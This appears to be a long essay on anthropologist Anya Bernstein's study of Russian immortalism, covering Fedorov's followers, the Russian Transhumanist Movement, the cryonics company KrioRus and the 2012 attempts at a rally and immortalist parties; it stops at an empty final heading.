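# Anya Bernstein on the Russian Transhumanist Movement and the politics of immortalism

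## Bernstein's study and the people in it

Anya Bernstein is a professor of anthropology at Harvard University who works on religion, death and the body in Russia. From 2013 she studied a loose group of people, centred on Moscow, who believe that humans can and should overcome death. Some run a cryonics company, some campaign for research into ageing, and some belong to a religious circle that expects science to raise the dead. They have held rallies, tried to found parties and looked to the Russian state for support, but their politics are less clear. In *Anya Bernstein*, an interview for the magazine *Sreda*, Kuchinov asked her whether she had ever met a politically engaged immortalist, and she said she had met almost none.

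Bernstein uses "immortalism" as a broad term for the view that death can and should be overcome, and applies it to two groups. Transhumanists want to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Many favour cryonics, the storage of dead people's bodies or brains in liquid nitrogen in the hope of reviving them later, though most scientists doubt that this will ever work. The Fedorovians, also called Cosmists, are present-day followers of the Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), and their version of immortalism is much older than transhumanism.

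### Fedorov's common cause

Fedorov was a teacher who became a librarian at Moscow's central library. He believed that the living owe their parents their lives back. *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, The Nation's review of Bernstein's book, outlines the doctrine. Humankind has a "resurrectory debt", an obligation to bring back everyone who has ever lived. Fedorov expected technology to one day rebuild the dead from bones and even specks of dust, though he said little about how. Since the Earth could not hold them all, people would have to settle space. He called this work the common cause, and he expected war and every other conflict to end once humankind put its whole energy into it.

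Fedorov's doctrine is thoroughly religious. He believed that people who took up the common cause could raise the dead themselves, without waiting for the Last Judgment, and could even avoid that judgment. Bernstein told Kuchinov that Fedorov mixed "ultra-reactionary and ultra-progressive ideas", and that she, like his followers and the left-wing artists who admire him, tends to play down the reactionary ones.

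The young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, whose calculations for liquid-fuelled rockets later contributed to the Soviet space programme, read at Fedorov's library. Russian Cosmism is the later name for the tradition that began with these two men and joins immortality with the settlement of space. The Soviet authorities made a hero of Tsiolkovsky but banned Fedorov, because they objected to his piety. Underground readers rediscovered Fedorov in the 1960s and 1970s. Svetlana Semenova, a literary scholar, wrote about him in samizdat (typescripts passed from hand to hand) and published the work legally once censorship loosened. Her daughter Anastasia Gacheva now directs the Fedorov Museum-Library in Moscow and is the best-known Fedorovian in Bernstein's study.

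### From Buryat lamas to frozen bodies

Bernstein came to these people indirectly. Her first book, *Religious Bodies Politic* (2013), is about the Buddhism of the Buryats, an indigenous people of Siberia, and particularly about what her Harvard University staff profile, *Anya Bernstein*, calls "emblematic bodies". One was that of Lama Itigelov, who died in 1927 and was remarkably well preserved when his followers exhumed him in 2002. Local lamas joked that he was "our Buryat Lenin". While reading about Lenin's embalming, Bernstein came across the suggestion that some of the Bolsheviks around Lenin had been followers of Fedorov and had wanted to keep the body for a later resurrection. She remains agnostic about whether that is true. Fedorov impressed her enough that she gave him a long footnote, but she says she then forgot about him for a couple of years.

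Bernstein returned to the subject when she had to design a course on the anthropology of death at the University of Michigan. While preparing it, she found an article on cryonics in the United States by a medical anthropologist, who saw cryonics as typically American, the work of white, male, libertarian technicians who spoke of freezing themselves as an investment and a form of insurance. Bernstein found this convincing. She also learned that the only cryonics company outside the United States at the time was KrioRus, in Moscow, and in the summer of 2013 she went to meet the people who ran it. One of the first things they advised was to include the Fedorovians in her research. She had not known that Fedorov had living followers, and had not expected cryonicists to send her to them.

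Bernstein then spent a year and a half doing fieldwork among the transhumanists. It changed her mind about the American article, because the Russian cryonicists talked less about investment than about relatives and care. This kind of ethnography is good for learning how people argue with each other and what they take for granted, but poorly suited to counting them. Bernstein does not use it to judge whether the transhumanists' science is sound. The Nation's reviewer notes that she leaves out the scientific consensus against cryonics because she is interested in what the practice means to people.

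The first large publication was an article in *American Ethnologist*. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015) looks at cryonics and at plans to build robotic bodies for transferred minds, and argues that the activists' quarrels over religion come from different assumptions about "the human". *The future of immortality* (Bernstein, 2019) is a book that extends the study to four chapters. The first shares its title with the article and covers KrioRus and the Avatar Project, the businessman Dmitry Itskov's scheme to move human minds into artificial bodies. The second takes its title from the common cause and has sections on burial and on the "apotheosis of death". The third covers ageing research and the "war on aging", and ends with a section called "A New National Idea". The fourth is about NeuroNet, a group that wants to link human brains directly. The book won the William A. Douglass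 Prize in Europeanist Anthropology in 2020. Bernstein's research has since moved to a project to restore an Ice Age ecosystem in Arctic Siberia, but her curriculum vitae (Bernstein, 2026) also lists new papers on kinship and immortality, including "To Give Birth to Parents".

### The Russian Transhumanist Movement

The Russian Transhumanist Movement is the central organisation on the transhumanist side. Sources differ on when it was founded. Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), in *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a social movement"), place its formation in 2003 and connect it with the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society. *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, Lifeboat Foundation's admiring biography of the Movement's best-known founder, says he co-founded it in 2004 and has since sat on the coordinating council that runs it.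 The two dates may mark different steps in the same process. The ideas predate both dates. Medvedev translated an international introduction to transhumanism, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, in 2002, and the Movement began its public work through an immortalist website, Bessmertie.ru ("bessmertie" is Russian for immortality).

Cheremnykh and Gubanov quote the Movement's manifesto from its own site. It defines transhumanism as a new humanist worldview that values each human life and holds that people can and should develop without limit, beyond what are now considered the natural bounds of their abilities. According to the manifesto, the world is changing so fast, and uncontrolled "supertechnologies" are so dangerous, that everyone must choose either to do nothing and let humanity perish or to build a splendid future together, "including for oneself". With that last phrase, the manifesto appeals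 to the reader's own wish to survive as well as to all humankind. The quoted passage doesn't address who should pay for this future or who should enjoy it first.

No sound estimate of the Movement's size exists. Cheremnykh and Gubanov rank it second in the world by membership, after the World Transhumanist Association, which they credit with more than 6,000 members. They give no figure for the Russian body, and their own article contradicts the ranking by listing 47,701 members for Itskov's organisation, Russia 2045. An anonymous and openly hostile wiki entry, *Russian Transhumanist Movement*, puts the number of active participants at no more than 100, mostly in Moscow. It also alleges that Medvedev and one colleague, Valerija Pride, were the only active members of the coordinating council, and that Medvedev once described the arrangement as "enlightened authoritarianism". The entry is weak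 evidence, but its low figure fits better with the complaints Bernstein heard from activists that they could not get thousands of people into the streets. The Movement seems most likely to have dozens of active members and a much wider audience online.

The Movement was small, but Polyakova's critical 2015 article, *Социальные практики российского трансгуманизма* ("Social practices of Russian transhumanism"), ranks it first among Russian transhumanist organizations until Russia 2045 appeared in 2011. Polyakova also notes that the Movement made cryonics its scientific priority. That choice reflects its leaders' roles at the cryonics company KrioRus. Medvedev, who trained in finance and left investment work for full-time activism, chairs the company's board, and Pride, a physicist by training, is its director.

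Two other transhumanists important to Bernstein's account, Mikhail Batin and Alexey Turchin, are based at a separate organisation, the Science for Life Extension Foundation. Batin, a businessman, founded it to support research on ageing. Turchin, its vice-president, is a futurologist who also runs a project called Digital Immortality Now. They co-wrote a book on whether the twenty-first century will bring immortality or global catastrophe. Medvedev also worked for the foundation in 2008 and 2009.

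### Where the two camps part

Fedorovians and transhumanists differ most obviously over God. Fedorovians are believers who see resurrection as a Christian task, while the leading transhumanists are atheists, Medvedev and Pride emphatically so. Bernstein's 2015 article helps explain why this is more than a difference of private faith. For the cryonicists, a person consists of memories stored in a brain, so preserving the brain preserves the person. Semenova thought that every particle of the body carries an imprint of the soul, and took the discovery of DNA as confirmation. Freezing a head and burying the rest is reasonable on the cryonicists' view, but it is much less clear what this would save if Semenova was right.

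The division between believers and atheists is less clear than either side supposes. When the founders of NeuroNet proposed merging minds into a collective consciousness, the transhumanists rejected the idea. They wanted the same unique person to live forever, and Bernstein told Kuchinov that this refusal "seems very Christian to me, although it comes from atheists".

The camps also disagree about whom to save. Fedorovians insist on saving everyone at the same time. They believe in apocatastasis, the doctrine of universal salvation that the theologian Origen developed in the third century, under which even the Devil is eventually saved. People constantly asked Semenova whether this included Hitler. She answered that resurrection would transfigure him, and the Fedorovians add, half joking, that he would repent and become a completely different person. When Semenova was dying, KrioRus offered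 her a free place in its storage vessels, and her daughter declined on her behalf. Semenova did not object to cryonics as such, but she did not want to return among a chosen few. Transhumanists would not describe themselves as saving a few, and Medvedev's stated goal is immortality for all, so the real disagreement is over timing. Cryonics can help only people who are frozen soon after death. That excludes nearly everyone who has ever died, and Fedorovians believe the debt is owed to those people.

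Fedorovians have a clearer idea than the transhumanists of the social order they want. They hope for something like socialism with a religious purpose, and Gacheva speaks of a kind of Christian socialism. In a year and a half, Bernstein heard nothing concrete from the transhumanists about a future political system. They told her that unless they promoted life extension, built a movement and did the research, everyone now alive would certainly be dead within a hundred years, so society could wait. She grants that there is "some logic in that" but also calls it politically naïve, which seems right. A frozen body needs someone to top up the nitrogen for decades, and a digitised mind needs servers and electricity. People who plan to live that way therefore have a larger stake in political stability than almost anyone, yet they took it for granted.

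In *Философия русского космизма как теоретическая основа современного социально-политического движения трансгуманистов*, a student paper comparing Cosmist and transhumanist writings, Krasnikov (2022) finds a similar contrast. The Cosmists worked towards a fixed ideal, whether paradise on Earth or communism in space, while transhumanists expect open-ended improvement and distrust final designs. The transhumanists Krasnikov discusses are mostly Western authors, so the paper is only indirect evidence about those in Moscow, but it suggests that some of the vagueness Bernstein met is common to transhumanism in general.

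In 2017, after her fieldwork, Bernstein was back in the United States finishing the book and following the Russian transhumanists on Facebook when they began to criticise capitalism, "and quite loudly". Turchin argued that commercial enterprise could not deliver immortality. Batin, who had once told her that the movement needed biology but could do without the social sciences, now described transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, which sounded to Bernstein like Fedorov.

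The two camps disagree about a great deal but stay in contact, constantly arguing with and denouncing each other. Bernstein's explanation is that "they have no one else to talk to". She describes how the Fedorovians once tried to teach a group of transhumanists, including Medvedev, to pronounce "apocatastasis". They rehearsed in chorus, and it took about fifteen minutes.

Bernstein also offers a more theoretical explanation, based on the anthropologist Paul Rabinow's term biosociality. Rabinow coined it for communities that form around a shared biological condition, usually a disease. In Bernstein's reading, transhumanists try to build such a community out of everyone, since they regard all human beings as terminally ill with ageing. Two early followers of Fedorov, Alexander Gorsky and Nikolai Setnitsky, had the same idea when they called on the mortals of all countries to unite. Bernstein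 sees a utopian politics in the transhumanists' attempt, though she otherwise describes them as "quite depoliticized". The two descriptions can both be true, because the activists had a constituency in mind, all of humanity, long before they had a programme.

### What Bernstein claims, and what she rejects

Bernstein speaks of immortalisms in the plural. Even one country contains several, and she points out that scholars know little about any that exist in Japan, Korea, India or Brazil. The people she studied wanted to be transformed as well as preserved, and some hoped to become rays of light and travel through the universe. She therefore disputes a suspicion she has met among fellow anthropologists, that wanting to live for ever is basically a conservative wish to keep the existing order.

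Bernstein has a narrower dispute with American scholarship, in which several researchers have called transhumanism a new techno-religion with its own story of the end of the world. She finds those motifs in Russia too, but thinks the label is too crude for a scene in which religious believers and atheists argue about the same resurrection. She wants to build theory from Russia, much as the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff did from the global South, and says she does not mean to exoticise the country or credit it with "radical alterity".

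Bernstein complained to Kuchinov that several reviewers had presented their own opinions as her arguments. Two of them attributed the Russian interest in immortality to falling birth rates and high mortality, another to the hardness of Russian life, and others brought in totalitarianism or the environmental crisis. Bernstein's own ranking counts against the demographic theory. She considers Russia's immortalist scene the second most important in the world, after that of the United States, where people live longer and are much richer. If early death and hardship produced immortalists, the order should be reversed.

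Bernstein finds it harder to avoid claims about national character. One reviewer wrote that Russian immortalism was more "spiritual" and "collectivist" than the Silicon Valley kind, and she concedes that she did discuss this, though without those labels. She also told Kuchinov that the "ends" and "goals" of history have always been central to Russian thought and that transhumanism is the latest reflection of this. That is close to a claim about the Russian mind, but she explains how the ideas were passed on through particular carriers, such as a librarian's manuscripts, Soviet philosophy and biology, and a small museum whose director argues with cryonicists. Ideas passed on in this way can also spread abroad, and Bernstein thinks that some are now finding readers there, including the theories of cooperation in evolution that both Cosmists and transhumanists drew on.

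## KrioRus and the case for cryonics as a public service

A handful of transhumanists started KrioRus to look after themselves and their families. In The Moscow Times' *Frozen Brains Awaiting Their Resurrection Day*, a report from the company's early days, the founders explain that they wanted somewhere to be stored until medicine could bring them back. At the time they had two brains in a metal vat in a former schoolhouse outside Moscow. One belonged to a 79-year-old former mathematics teacher. She died before KrioRus existed, so her grandson kept her brain on dry ice in her old bedroom for seven months. Danila Medvedev, then 25 and the Russian representative of the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, helped him.

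The Moscow Times dates KrioRus to 2005, as does *From The Cradle To The Vat, Russia's 'Temporarily Dead' Await Immortality*, a profile of Medvedev by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, which names the Russian Transhumanist Movement as the company's founder. Valerija Pride, the company's director, gives 2006. In ForkLog's *Inside Russia’s cryonics industry*, an interview from March 2026, she recalled that eight people at a seminar on life extension realised they wanted to freeze themselves one day and that American services cost too much. They found a storage vessel, rented a small space and registered a company. Perhaps the group started work in 2005 and registered the company a year later. The Nation counts three founders, RealClearHistory's *Russia's Frozen Body Fight* (2021) counts seven and RFE/RL counts nine.

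Pride also described the procedure. KrioRus starts only after a doctor has pronounced death, because freezing a living person would count as euthanasia, which Russian law bans. Staff cool the body with ice to just above zero, while surgeons wash out the blood and replace it with a cryoprotectant, a fluid that sets into a gel instead of forming ice crystals that would tear the cells. This takes four to fourteen hours. Over the next ten days the temperature falls to −196°C, and the body then goes into a dewar, a three-metre vacuum flask full of liquid nitrogen. Each dewar holds up to ten bodies, head down so that the brains would stay cold longest if the nitrogen ran low. The flasks need no electricity, but they need regular refills. In Radio Liberty's *Unholy Relics* (2017), a reporter who visited the company's metal shed in Sergiyev Posad found that a tanker came every three weeks.

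The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze* (2020) notes that there is no evidence that anyone will be able to revive these people. Pride points to the successful freezing and thawing of a rat's kidney, a much simpler organ than the human brain. Igor Artyukhov, a biophysicist who co-founded KrioRus and is its science director, told RFE/RL that he was "very skeptical" but would be no worse off if cryonics failed.

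KrioRus had 71 patients, as it calls them, from 15 countries around the time Bernstein's book came out. Pride put the figure at 106 in March 2026, or fewer than six new patients a year. In *Россия занимает второе место в мире по числу крионированных пациентов* ("Russia ranks second in the world for number of cryonics patients"), RIA Novosti (2026) published Artyukhov's wider count of 109 patients in Russia, 566 in the United States and 740 worldwide.

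### Medvedev's pyramids for everyone

Medvedev told Radio Liberty that ancient Egypt had pyramids only for the pharaohs, whereas he wants to build them for everyone and freeze a million people a year in Russia. KrioRus froze two people in 2016, and its annual turnover was about $250,000. Medvedev calls the work social entrepreneurship.

Medvedev, once an analyst at a Finnish investment fund, now works as a futurologist. In Realnoe Vremya's *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic*, he says his job is to combine rival models of the future, such as one in which technology makes people immortal and one in which natural resources run out. He thinks humanity must either develop radical technologies or collapse. He admits that he and other transhumanists were wrong to think, at the start of the century, that progress towards their goals was unstoppable, and he now says that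 people, himself included, have to push for it. He had his grandmother's brain frozen to save her identity, and he says the technology to revive her depends mainly on him and people who share his "civil position".

Medvedev compares cryonics with the hygiene movement of the nineteenth century. Once scientists understood how infection spread, hygienists campaigned for clean water and well-lit houses, hospitals adopted antiseptics, and the campaigners became a strong political force in Europe. He complains that cryonics has no such movement because large medical and financial organisations have heard of it but none considers it their responsibility. The comparison treats death as a public health problem, which is the best argument for asking the state to help. But unlike the hygienists, who could show that fewer people were dying, cryonicists have no results to show a health ministry, and by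 Medvedev's own forecast they won't have any for 40 or 50 years.

Medvedev is an atheist, but he says he is following Fedorov's plan. He argues that until people can defeat death for the living, they should at least stop destroying the dead. On this view, freezing is a temporary duty on the way to the resurrection of everyone that Fedorov planned, but God has no part in it. Medvedev has also taken up at least one cause unrelated to ageing. When he learned that forced labour still existed in Russia, he decided that he could not work on the human being of the future while people were still buying and selling each other. He joined the anti-slavery movement Alternative, and KrioRus hired a man freed from a brickworks in Dagestan as its watchman.

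### Care between generations

Bernstein told Kuchinov that the first thing people at KrioRus did was freeze their relatives and even their pets. Pride had frozen her mother in 2008. According to The Nation, the founders' main goal was to offer free or cheap cryonics to activists' relatives and pets. The American study had led Bernstein to expect that cryonics was libertarian by nature, and that people at KrioRus would instead talk about freezing as an investment in themselves.

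Bernstein therefore describes KrioRus as practising "a form of long-term and intergenerational caregiving". Frozen patients depend on living people to look after the vats, and later on people not yet born to decide that reviving them is worth the effort. If those people do revive them, they will be doing for their forebears what Fedorov thought every generation owed its parents.

The cryonicists told Bernstein that cryonics ought to be a state programme, like medical insurance, so that everyone could have it. They said that conditions in Russia forced them to run a company, and that this was perhaps not the ethical way to do it. "No one in America says that," Bernstein told Kuchinov. She concludes that cryonics has no fixed politics. People in each country make something different of it, and she expects it would differ again in Korea or Japan.

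Interviews with KrioRus's customers support much of this. A Moscow pensioner who had her mother frozen in 2012 later bought a contract for herself, telling RFE/RL that her mother would need someone to help her when she woke up. The two contracts cost her $72,000. Turlyun, reporting for Reuters, spoke to a man who had paid to freeze his mother's brain because he thought it was their only chance to meet again. But the pensioner also blamed Russian state medicine for her mother's death and hoped to wake up in a country with better doctors. Someone who goes to a private company because the state's doctors failed her may not want the state to run cryonics as well.

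Relatives don't always follow the wishes of the dead, either. Medvedev warns clients that "the biggest enemy of a cryopatient is his relatives", and tells of a man who had signed and paid for a contract, but whose wife had him cremated because she hoped to get the money back.

### The comparison with America

Sophie Pinkham, who reviewed the book for The Nation, finds Bernstein's argument about care "somewhat shaky". American cryonicists have also focused on preserving relatives, especially parents, and anyone who agrees to be frozen has to trust future generations. Pinkham adds that Bernstein mentions American cryonics only in passing.

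Pinkham is right about care, because freezing parents can't set the Russians apart if American cryonicists do it too. But her objection doesn't apply to the demand for a state programme. Even one group of cryonicists who want the state to provide cryonics for everyone is enough to support Bernstein's more modest conclusion, that cryonics need not be libertarian. Bernstein's stronger claim, that KrioRus is profoundly different from the American companies, would need an equally close study of those companies. She has continued to work on kinship, and the curriculum vitae she published in 2026 lists a paper in progress on "the Cryonic Bond Across Species" (Bernstein, 2026).

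Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* reviews Bernstein's book together with *On Not Dying* (2020), Abou Farman's ethnography of American transhumanists, and comes closer to a real comparison. The reviewer finds that the Russian projects are often openly collectivist and try to restore the past as well as transform the future, while many of Farman's subjects lean towards libertarian individualism. The reviewer also notes that American transhumanism is the unstated "other" throughout Bernstein's book. Farman's research gives her contrast some independent support, but each anthropologist studied one country and asked different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the cryonicists and how much from the anthropologists' approaches.

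Some of the contrast also comes from how the cryonicists describe themselves. Years before Bernstein's fieldwork, Yury Pichugin, a cryobiologist who had left Ukraine for the Cryonics Institute, told The Moscow Times that Russians had "a more communal mindset than Americans" and were better suited to cryonics. Medvedev told Radio Liberty that Russians were building a communal transhumanism and Americans an individual one. They may well believe this, but their statements are weak evidence of how KrioRus works. The company has always charged outsiders. In about 2017 the price was $36,000 for a whole body, much less than the $200,000 charged by Alcor, one of the two American companies, but far more than most Russians could pay.

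Pride's more recent remarks sound rather like the American study. She told ForkLog that KrioRus was building up a fund of property, shares and cryptocurrency to insure the company, and that clients' bequests would help pay for reviving them. When the interviewer raised the fear that only billionaires would get to live for ever, she replied that all technologies become cheaper with time, as penicillin did. Her reply relies on people waiting for prices to fall, which a state programme would be meant to make unnecessary.

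### Body and soul

Many Orthodox believers find cryonics appalling whoever pays for it. In Russian Orthodox tradition the soul leaves the body 40 days after death, so they see a frozen body as a corpse that should have been buried. Bernstein found that some of KrioRus's neighbours feared an invasion of zombies, although the owners told Radio Liberty that most local people didn't mind. The location probably made the objections stronger, because Sergiyev Posad has one of the holiest monasteries in Russia, where pilgrims venerate the relics of St Sergius.

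Cryonicists answer that death happens in stages and is complete only once the body has begun to decompose. Since they care mainly about the brain, they can also offer families a compromise. Surgeons remove the brain and hide the signs, and the family buries the rest with a priest present. This costs about a third as much as freezing the whole body, and cryonicists consider it the more ideologically advanced choice. Yet Pride says that many people pay for the whole body because they find it hard to part with the body, and that some pay extra to put on a special suit and look at it through glass. They seem to want something like a grave to visit. Medvedev has noticed this too, and has suggested selling cryonics as an alternative to funerals, since many people can't bear to think of their relatives rotting.

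When KrioRus offered Semenova a free place, she refused to take part until cryonics became a socialised practice, open to everyone. Her objection was not about the 40 days. The cryonicists told Bernstein they wanted something very similar, but Semenova was not prepared to benefit from the private company they were willing to run in the meantime. Pride has since similarly told ForkLog that all the dead, including dictators, deserve a second chance.

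### The split at KrioRus

By 2021 Pride and Medvedev led rival cryonics businesses that claimed the same patients. News of the Weird's *New World Order* (2021), which summarises a report in Slate, says 81 patients were in dispute. It says that on 7 September Pride, who also uses the surname Udalova, reportedly broke into a storage site Medvedev controlled and loaded vessels with bodies onto a truck, spilling liquid nitrogen. According to RealClearHistory, she had cut a hole in the wall in broad daylight. Tangermann's *Woman Accused of Stealing Cryogenically Preserved Human Bodies* reports that the police stopped the removal. Pride later moved the large vessels to a new building in the Tver region. She told ForkLog in 2026 that every inspection had found the company's actions lawful, and that further disputes were impossible because she was now the sole owner.

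Bernstein described the trust that cryonicists place in future carers but did not claim it was safe, so the quarrel doesn't refute her description. It even gave Medvedev an answer to people who ask why anyone in the future would want these patients, since two groups were already fighting over them. But it does weaken any case for cryonics that relies on this trust. The patients had entrusted themselves to a small group with a common purpose, and within about 15 years the group had split over who controlled the vats. Russian law regards the patients as dead, so they had no say in the dispute.

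American patients have fared worse. RFE/RL reports that nine bodies thawed and decomposed at a Californian facility in the early 1980s. Small private organisations that make very long promises share this weakness, and it is a better argument for public provision than national character is. Pride has a more limited plan, which is to turn KrioRus into a trust that will outlast her. She says that thousands of supporters would step in to save the company if it were in danger. A state programme would not depend on its founders getting along, but it would depend on the state's survival, and the Soviet Union, where KrioRus's older Russian patients spent most of their lives, lasted only 69 years.

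## The 2012 rally and the attempts to found immortalist parties

In 2012 Russian immortalists used a rally and two political parties to try to persuade the state to pay for the fight against death. Bernstein's book opens with the Rally for Radical Life Extension, and The Nation quotes part of her description. A few dozen people gathered in front of the Karl Marx monument in Moscow. A middle-aged man held a placard reading "Old People Should Live", and someone else's poster read "I Want to Be a GMO". A young man rode around the monument on an electric unicycle.

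IEET's *Second Transhumanist Political Meeting in Moscow* (2012), a notice from a technology think tank, reports a transhumanist demonstration opposite the Bolshoi Theatre on Saturday 22 September. The Marx monument faces the Bolshoi, so this is almost certainly the rally Bernstein describes. She first visited KrioRus the following summer, so she may have reconstructed the scene from recordings and other people's memories.

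The speakers included Anastasia Gacheva, the Fedorovian, and Valerija Pride, the atheist director of KrioRus. Gacheva told the crowd that every social utopia had failed because people die. "Mortal man cannot be made happy," she said. "This is why communism did not succeed." The Nation's reviewer calls this a novel diagnosis and lists more familiar ones, such as the command economy and the Cold War. Gacheva's claim is weak as history, because people also died in the countries that outlasted the Soviet Union. It makes more sense as a claim about priorities. Gacheva told Bernstein that the Soviet Union had taught people to value friendship and mutual aid, and that it had even been shameful to be rich. She seems to think the Soviets were partly right about how people should live together but tried to build their society before anyone had dealt with death.

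### A patients' movement for everyone

The transhumanists also put death first, but they argue from medicine. If everyone is terminally ill with ageing, everyone is a patient, and patients can organise. This is the practical side of what Bernstein calls biosociality. She told Kuchinov that transhumanists know how patients' organisations work. These groups defend their members' right to existing drugs and press for new ones, and the transhumanists want to do the same for all mortals.

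The transhumanists' favourite example is the AIDS activism of the 1980s. People with AIDS lobbied governments and drug companies, held huge demonstrations and forced the development of many new drugs. The example appeals to them because the activists used politics to get results from science, without having to wait for a revolution or a change in human nature.

The early Fedorovians' call, "Mortals of all countries, unite!", replaces "proletarians" with "mortals" in the Communist slogan, which is inscribed on the monument where the rally took place. Marx's proletarians had an opponent in the class that employed them, but mortals have no such opponent, because no class benefits from staying immortal while others age. That ought to make the cause easy to support, but it also makes it hard to organise, because activists can demand concessions only from a government whose members are ageing too.

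The comparison with AIDS has a similar problem. Many people with AIDS in the 1980s were young and expected to die within a few years, and they knew that most people around them did not face the same danger. Ageing is slow and universal, and most people consider it natural. A healthy 30-year-old can agree with everything on the placards and still have no reason to attend a rally on a particular Saturday, so a crowd of a few dozen is roughly what one would expect.

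### The Longevity Party

Founding a party was unusually easy in Russia that year. The Moscow Times' *68 New Parties Seeking Registration* (2012) describes a bill to cut the number of members a party needed from 40,000 to 500. By the end of March, 85 organisations had applied to register, according to The Moscow Times' *'Against All' Among 85 Parties Applying for Registration* (2012). Interfax's *Russian Pensioners Party registered under new law* (2012) reports that President Dmitry Medvedev signed the law on 3 April. Russia had seven registered parties at the parliamentary election of December 2011, and The Moscow Times' *First Nationalist Party Registered by Justice Ministry* (2012) puts the number at 26 by 20 June.

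Two groups of immortalists tried to join them. Bernstein did not discuss either party with Kuchinov, and neither appears in a section heading of her book, so this account of them relies on the founders and the press.

The first group met in Moscow in July 2012. Maria Konovalenko (2012), in *Russians Create the "Longevity Party"*, announced that ten people had taken the first step towards a party, and named four of them: Mikhail Batin, Alexey Turchin, Leonid Kaganov and Elena Milova. Konovalenko, a longevity activist, believed that nobody had yet turned the wish to live longer into a political movement. The party's main goal was to let people live for as long as they liked while staying young and healthy. It would do this by promoting research in fields such as regenerative medicine, the genetics of ageing and the computer modelling of biological processes. Konovalenko called it a "100% transhumanist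 party", but it made only modest requests of the authorities, asking them to support life-extension technology and provide more money for research.

The founders still had to write a programme, find at least two representatives in each of 42 regions, just over half of the 83 that Russia then had, and hold a founding meeting. The law also required 500 party members. Only then could they register and eventually appear on the ballot. The new rules suited a small party with supporters all over the country, but the Russian Transhumanist Movement probably had only dozens of active members, mostly in Moscow.

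Batin must have understood this better than most, since few people in Bernstein's study can have known as much about Russian politics outside Moscow. He won a seat in the Kostroma regional parliament in 2004, where he worked on social policy, and led the region's federation of trade unions from 2005 to 2008.

### Itskov's Evolution 2045

At about the same time, Dmitry Itskov, the media businessman who wanted to move human minds into artificial bodies, announced a second party with more money behind it, Evolution 2045. According to the announcement, quoted in *A Political Party for the 2045 Initiative* on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, the party would be based in Russia but have global aims. It would argue for "a new strategy for human development" and inspire other countries to compete in building a bright future instead of in an arms race.

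Itskov's project was more specific about technology than about politics. According to Rubleva's *I, Robot* (2013), his team planned to demonstrate by 2020 an artificial copy of a person that its user would control through a neural interface. Next would come an artificial body for the brain of a dying person, which would extend life by up to 200 or 300 years, and finally a hologram-like host for the mind alone. This plan described the bodies voters could expect, but not how the party would pay for them or who would get them first.

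In June 2012 Itskov also published an appeal asking everyone on the Forbes list of billionaires to invest. He told Rubleva that nobody had answered publicly, though some had shown interest in private. His manifesto gave Russia the leading role in the project, but Russian officials were slow to support it. "I managed to speak to some of them, but it was inconclusive," he said. He added that it did not matter which country the work was done in, which probably made it harder to persuade officials that Russia should lead it.

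Rubleva thought indifference was a bigger threat to Itskov than repression. She wrote that Russians distrusted grand abstract ideas after 20 years of chaos, and one visitor to the project's discussion board suggested that they first learn to assemble a Lada properly. This is a journalist's impression, but it is consistent with the size of the rally.

### What became of the parties

Reports conflict over whether Evolution 2045 ever legally existed. VICE's *Russian Billionaire Dmitry Itskov Plans on Becoming Immortal by 2045* says Itskov had registered it. Fight Aging! mentions only a website for a "party concept" and treats the party as publicity, much like Itskov's conferences.

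The official record supports the blog. *Политические партии в Российской Федерации. 2014 год* ("Political parties in the Russian Federation, 2014"), a handbook from the Central Election Commission and the Justice Ministry by T. V. Vagina, S. V. Vasilyev and colleagues (2014), lists all 75 parties registered as of 15 February 2014. Neither Evolution 2045 nor any longevity party is among them. The list includes nine parties that did not yet have the right to contest elections, five of which had no registered regional branches, so it would also include an immortalist party that had completed only the first stage of registration. A party could have registered and dissolved before that date, but there is no sign that either did. VICE probably mistook an announcement for a registration.

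Eccentric aims evidently did not stop a party from registering. By 2014 Russia had registered parties for gardeners, motorists and monarchists, as well as Against All, which was among the applicants in March 2012. The most likely reason the immortalists never registered a party is that they did not gather enough people to apply. There is no evidence that the ministry turned them down.

The founders went back to other kinds of activism. In *I am an International Radical Life Extension Activist*, Turchin (2015) describes the street actions he organised, starting in December 2012 with signs for life extension in the main square of Brussels. In 2014 he held a small demonstration at Google's headquarters in support of Calico, the company's venture into ageing research, and another near the White House. By then he also wanted to make preventing the end of civilisation a political issue, and participants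 at an action in Hong Kong raised safe artificial intelligence. In Moscow he organised only small photo sessions with posters. He notes that short sessions usually need no police permission. This makes them very easy to organise, but they don't put much pressure on a government.

Batin later founded Open Longevity with Anastasia Egorova. *Building Support for the War Against Aging* describes it as a non-profit organisation that wants complete transparency in ageing research. *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging*, a later profile, still calls him an activist in a field of mostly scientists and entrepreneurs, and compares his manner to a revolutionary's.

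### One demand and no programme

Bernstein called the transhumanists "quite depoliticized" because she saw in them no idea of the political system they wanted to live under. They did campaign, rallying outside the Bolshoi and trying to found parties, but their parties showed little sign of such an idea.

The Longevity Party's only demand was that the state spend more on defeating ageing. That would be enough for a lobby, but a party's deputies would also have to vote on pensions, courts and wars. In announcing the party, Konovalenko did not indicate how they would have voted, or even explain who should receive the first treatments. This criticism may be unfair, since the party was only a few days old and its founders still meant to write a programme. But Bernstein, who began her fieldwork a year later, found no programme either.

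Evolution 2045 had the opposite problem, because it offered a vision of society without any institutions. It wanted a new direction for the whole species, and according to VICE, Itskov's movement also called for a new religion and a new ethics because existing ones were inadequate for people who lived for ever.

The Biocosmists, anarchists and immortalists of the early twentieth century, treated death and inequality as a single evil and fought both. Bernstein says they had a specific political programme, which today's transhumanists lack. Fight Aging! more hopefully compares immortalist parties to Europe's Green parties, which grew out of a movement with one main concern and became an established part of politics. But the Greens had enough supporters to win seats, and once in office they had to take positions on everything else.

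Bernstein attributes the transhumanists' lack of politics partly to their generation. She told Kuchinov that Russians in their thirties and forties stay out of political movements because they think such movements are superfluous. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't fit Batin, the movement's best-known politician, who was about 40 and had already been a regional deputy and a union leader. The movement as a whole may have been politically naïve, but inexperience doesn't explain why Batin told Bernstein that the cause needed biology and nothing else. He seems to have decided that ordinary politics was a distraction from the one problem that mattered.

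### The turn against capitalism

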